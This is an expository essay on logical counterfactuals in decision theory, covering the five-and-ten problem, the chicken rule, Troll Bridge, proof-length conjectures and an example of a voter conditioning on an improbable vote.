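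Exploration also shows only what happens when an agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if she could get away with it. A random theft might go well for the guard, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it and might not bother to punish a single lapse. But if she concluded that stealing was worthwhile and made a habit of it, the interviewer would see this and not hire her.

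### Taking oneself out of the description

Another way to avoid dividing by zero is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from the probabilities of the acts. An agent can then have a definite expectation about taking the \$10 even if it is certain that it won't, but this leaves open what that expectation should be. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, which its author calls a "brain-dump", argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional ones. Otherwise, someone could offer the agent a series of bets that it would accept one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. This argument is weak for an act the agent never performs, because a bet on what follows from taking the \$10 is called off if the agent takes the \$5. If the agent performs an act only when a ray hits it, its expectation conditional on that act still assumes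 that the ray has hit it.

We could instead stop the program from reasoning about its own act at all. Benson-Tilsen points out that the program could replace the description of itself with a variable, $\pi$, that stands for any program, and then calculate how much a $\pi$ that takes 10 receives. The answer is 10 whatever the program itself is going to do, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. In another version, the program considers a near-double that is identical except that someone has set this one choice in advance.

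This solves the five-and-ten problem completely, but it loses one advantage of self-reference. When an agent reasons by proving things about its own output, the proofs automatically cover its copies, so nobody has to tell it where they are. The procedure that Soares and Fallenstein studied in 2015 has this advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, it first searches for a proof that either act leads to its best outcome, in which it defects and the copy cooperates. It finds none. It then searches for a way to get the second-best outcome, proves that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation, and cooperates.

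If we replace only the program itself with a near-double, the copy still runs the original code, so defecting looks better. An opponent who can read code causes a similar problem. Suppose she cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on hers. A near-double with a fixed choice doesn't respond to her, so she defects against it. The program concludes that she will defect whatever it does, so it defects too.

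Using the variable is surgery on the act, performed on a program instead of a causal graph, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses. We could put the variable everywhere the same reasoning occurs, but we would again need to know which systems carry out that reasoning.

### The troll under the bridge

*Troll Bridge* tests whether the chicken rule and exploration solve the problem. An agent must decide whether to cross a bridge, which a troll will blow up if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up is worth −10.

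In the first version, the agent acts only on what it can prove in Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. So the agent can't prove that crossing is safe, and it understandably stays. Much more strangely, it also proves that the bridge would blow up if it crossed.

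The second version gives the agent probabilities and a chicken rule. The agent crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability zero to staying. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected value, or stays if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent is certain of everything it can prove, so it can reason as follows.

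1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that I cross.
3. Given that proof, crossing has an expected value of −10, which is worse than staying. So I must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

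The agent becomes certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it stays. If it had instead given a 1% chance to crossing for the dumb reason, it would have valued crossing at $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 10 = 9.8$. The agent would refuse to cross however small the penalty for an explosion, even if it were only a millionth of a point.

An agent that explores does no better if the troll also counts random crossing as a dumb reason. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that gradually learns mathematics might cross safely many times, collect 10 each time, and then one day find the proof and never cross again. A simple learner that does no logical reasoning can avoid this, because it keeps crossing if it starts out confident enough about crossing.

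One reader defended the agent's reasoning in the first version, arguing that if the agent crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge really would blow up. Someone replied in the discussion that when you consider a chess move, you have to work out where it leads without assuming that you must have gone mad to play it. Otherwise, you might avoid a good move only because it looks mad, even though it looks that way only because you always avoid it.

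The defence is quite good for an agent that can act only on proofs. It is much weaker for an agent that could weigh probabilities, because that agent becomes certain of an explosion it had good reason to think unlikely. *Troll Bridge* compares this to the smoking problem, because crossing is bad only as a sign that something is wrong inside the agent.

The chicken rule is needed to block the proofs in the five-and-ten problem, but it makes a new proof possible. *Troll Bridge* concedes that the problem may be too hard. It also claims that the argument applies to any agent that accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. This claim is open to dispute, because an agent with a limited search can prove only finitely many things, and the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such a system.

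*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports more progress on the related question of when an agent will keep its present properties over time. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that must prove their acts meet some standard before acting, because an agent can't prove in general that whatever a later version of itself proves will be true. Stuart Armstrong had noticed that agents that reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle. The paper sketches basic positive results for such agents, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best in advance. These results are a reason for optimism about agents that trust their later selves, but they don't tell an agent what to expect from an act it is sure it won't perform.

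### Trusting the shorter proof

Scott Garrabrant conjectured that genuine consequences have shorter proofs than spurious ones. Under this conjecture, if "the agent does $X$" gives a much shorter proof of $Y$ than of the opposite of $Y$, then $Y$ is what would really follow. The conjecture is appealing because we can often read a genuine consequence directly from the description of the surroundings, whereas proving a spurious one seems to require reasoning about how the agent reasons.

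*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a program that chooses between two acts. The first yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The second yields 5. The program takes the first act only if it can prove that this act yields 10. We can then prove that if it takes the first act, it gets 0.

1. Suppose that it takes the first act and doesn't get 0. Then arithmetic is consistent.
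2. It takes the first act only if there is a proof that this act pays 10, so there is such a proof.
3. Arithmetic can verify that the program's search succeeds. So it also proves that the program takes the first act, that it gets 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent.
4. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, which contradicts step 1.

There is no proof that the first act would yield anything other than 0, so the conjecture implies that it would have yielded 0. But mathematicians have strong reason to think that arithmetic is consistent, and if it is, the natural answer is 10. Limiting the length of the program's search doesn't help, because the length of the misleading proof grows only with the logarithm of the limit, while any proof that the first act yields 10 has to be longer than the limit.

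The counterexample points to an error in the second step, which reasons backwards from the act to what must have caused it. Lewis excluded this kind of backtracking from ordinary counterfactuals. Surgery would prevent it by cutting the link between the search and the act, but nobody has a good equivalent for logic.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the idea by also assuming that arithmetic is consistent. This assumption and the supposition that the program takes the first act lead to a contradiction, so everything is provable, but some proofs are still shorter than others. The proof that the payoff is 10 follows directly from the code, while the proof that it is 0 has to include a proof of Gödel's theorem. Comparing lengths gives the right answer here, but according to a note at the top of the essay, someone has found a counterexample to the new version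 too. *Counterfactual Induction* builds the ranking into a formal system of belief that gives definite answers about impossible worlds, which requires generalizing the usual notion of a probability distribution.

### A voter who is nearly certain

The woman about to cast a protest vote for Boyd doesn't have to worry about Löb's theorem, because she can't read her own code and doesn't decide by searching for proofs about herself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people have no trouble taking the \$10, even if they think they would have to be blind to take the \$5. An absurd belief about the worse option does no harm, but the program is in trouble because it has one about the better option.

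Conditioning on an improbable act is a real problem for her, though. Suppose that she gives herself a one in 1,000 chance of marking Archer's name by mistake and a one in 10,000 chance of changing her mind. If she now supposes that her ballot has a mark for Archer, the probability that it was a slip is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.0001} \approx 0.91.$$

So when she conditions on voting for Archer, she is mostly imagining that she marked her ballot by mistake. This matters if she treats her vote as evidence about the other 3,000 protest voters. A considered vote for Archer might be evidence of a shift of 60 votes among them, but a slip is no evidence of a shift, so on average she should expect only about 5. If she were wavering, with a one in 20 chance of changing her mind, the probability that a vote for Archer was a slip would be only 2%, and she could nearly ignore it.

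A person's certainty about what she will choose can also lead her to keep choosing it, much as the agent's habit of taking the \$5 sustains itself. Someone who has always voted for one party may think that she would have to be ill or very confused to vote for another, and count this against the other party. But this has no bearing on how well that party's candidate would govern.

The safeguards for programs work badly for a person. If she followed the chicken rule with a threshold, she would have to do anything she was almost sure she wouldn't do, such as jumping off a roof. Exploration works for choices people often repeat and can learn from, such as where to have lunch. But if she occasionally voted at random, she would still never see how the same election would have gone with a different vote. And if she decided her vote by tossing a coin, she would learn nothing from it about people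 who think like her.

It makes more sense for her to go back to an earlier branch-point, as Fernandes recommends for reasoning about evidence. From a time before she read the leaflets, most of the ways she might end up voting for Archer are ordinary changes of mind, not slips of the pencil.

On election night, she is in the same position as the procedure that had to advise a program whose choice it already knew. She knows she voted for Boyd, so as a matter of logic, "if I voted for Archer, he won by a landslide" is true. She doesn't believe that voting for Archer would have caused a landslide, because she sets aside her knowledge of how she voted before imagining voting differently. People do this easily, but Demski and Garrabrant think nobody yet understands how.
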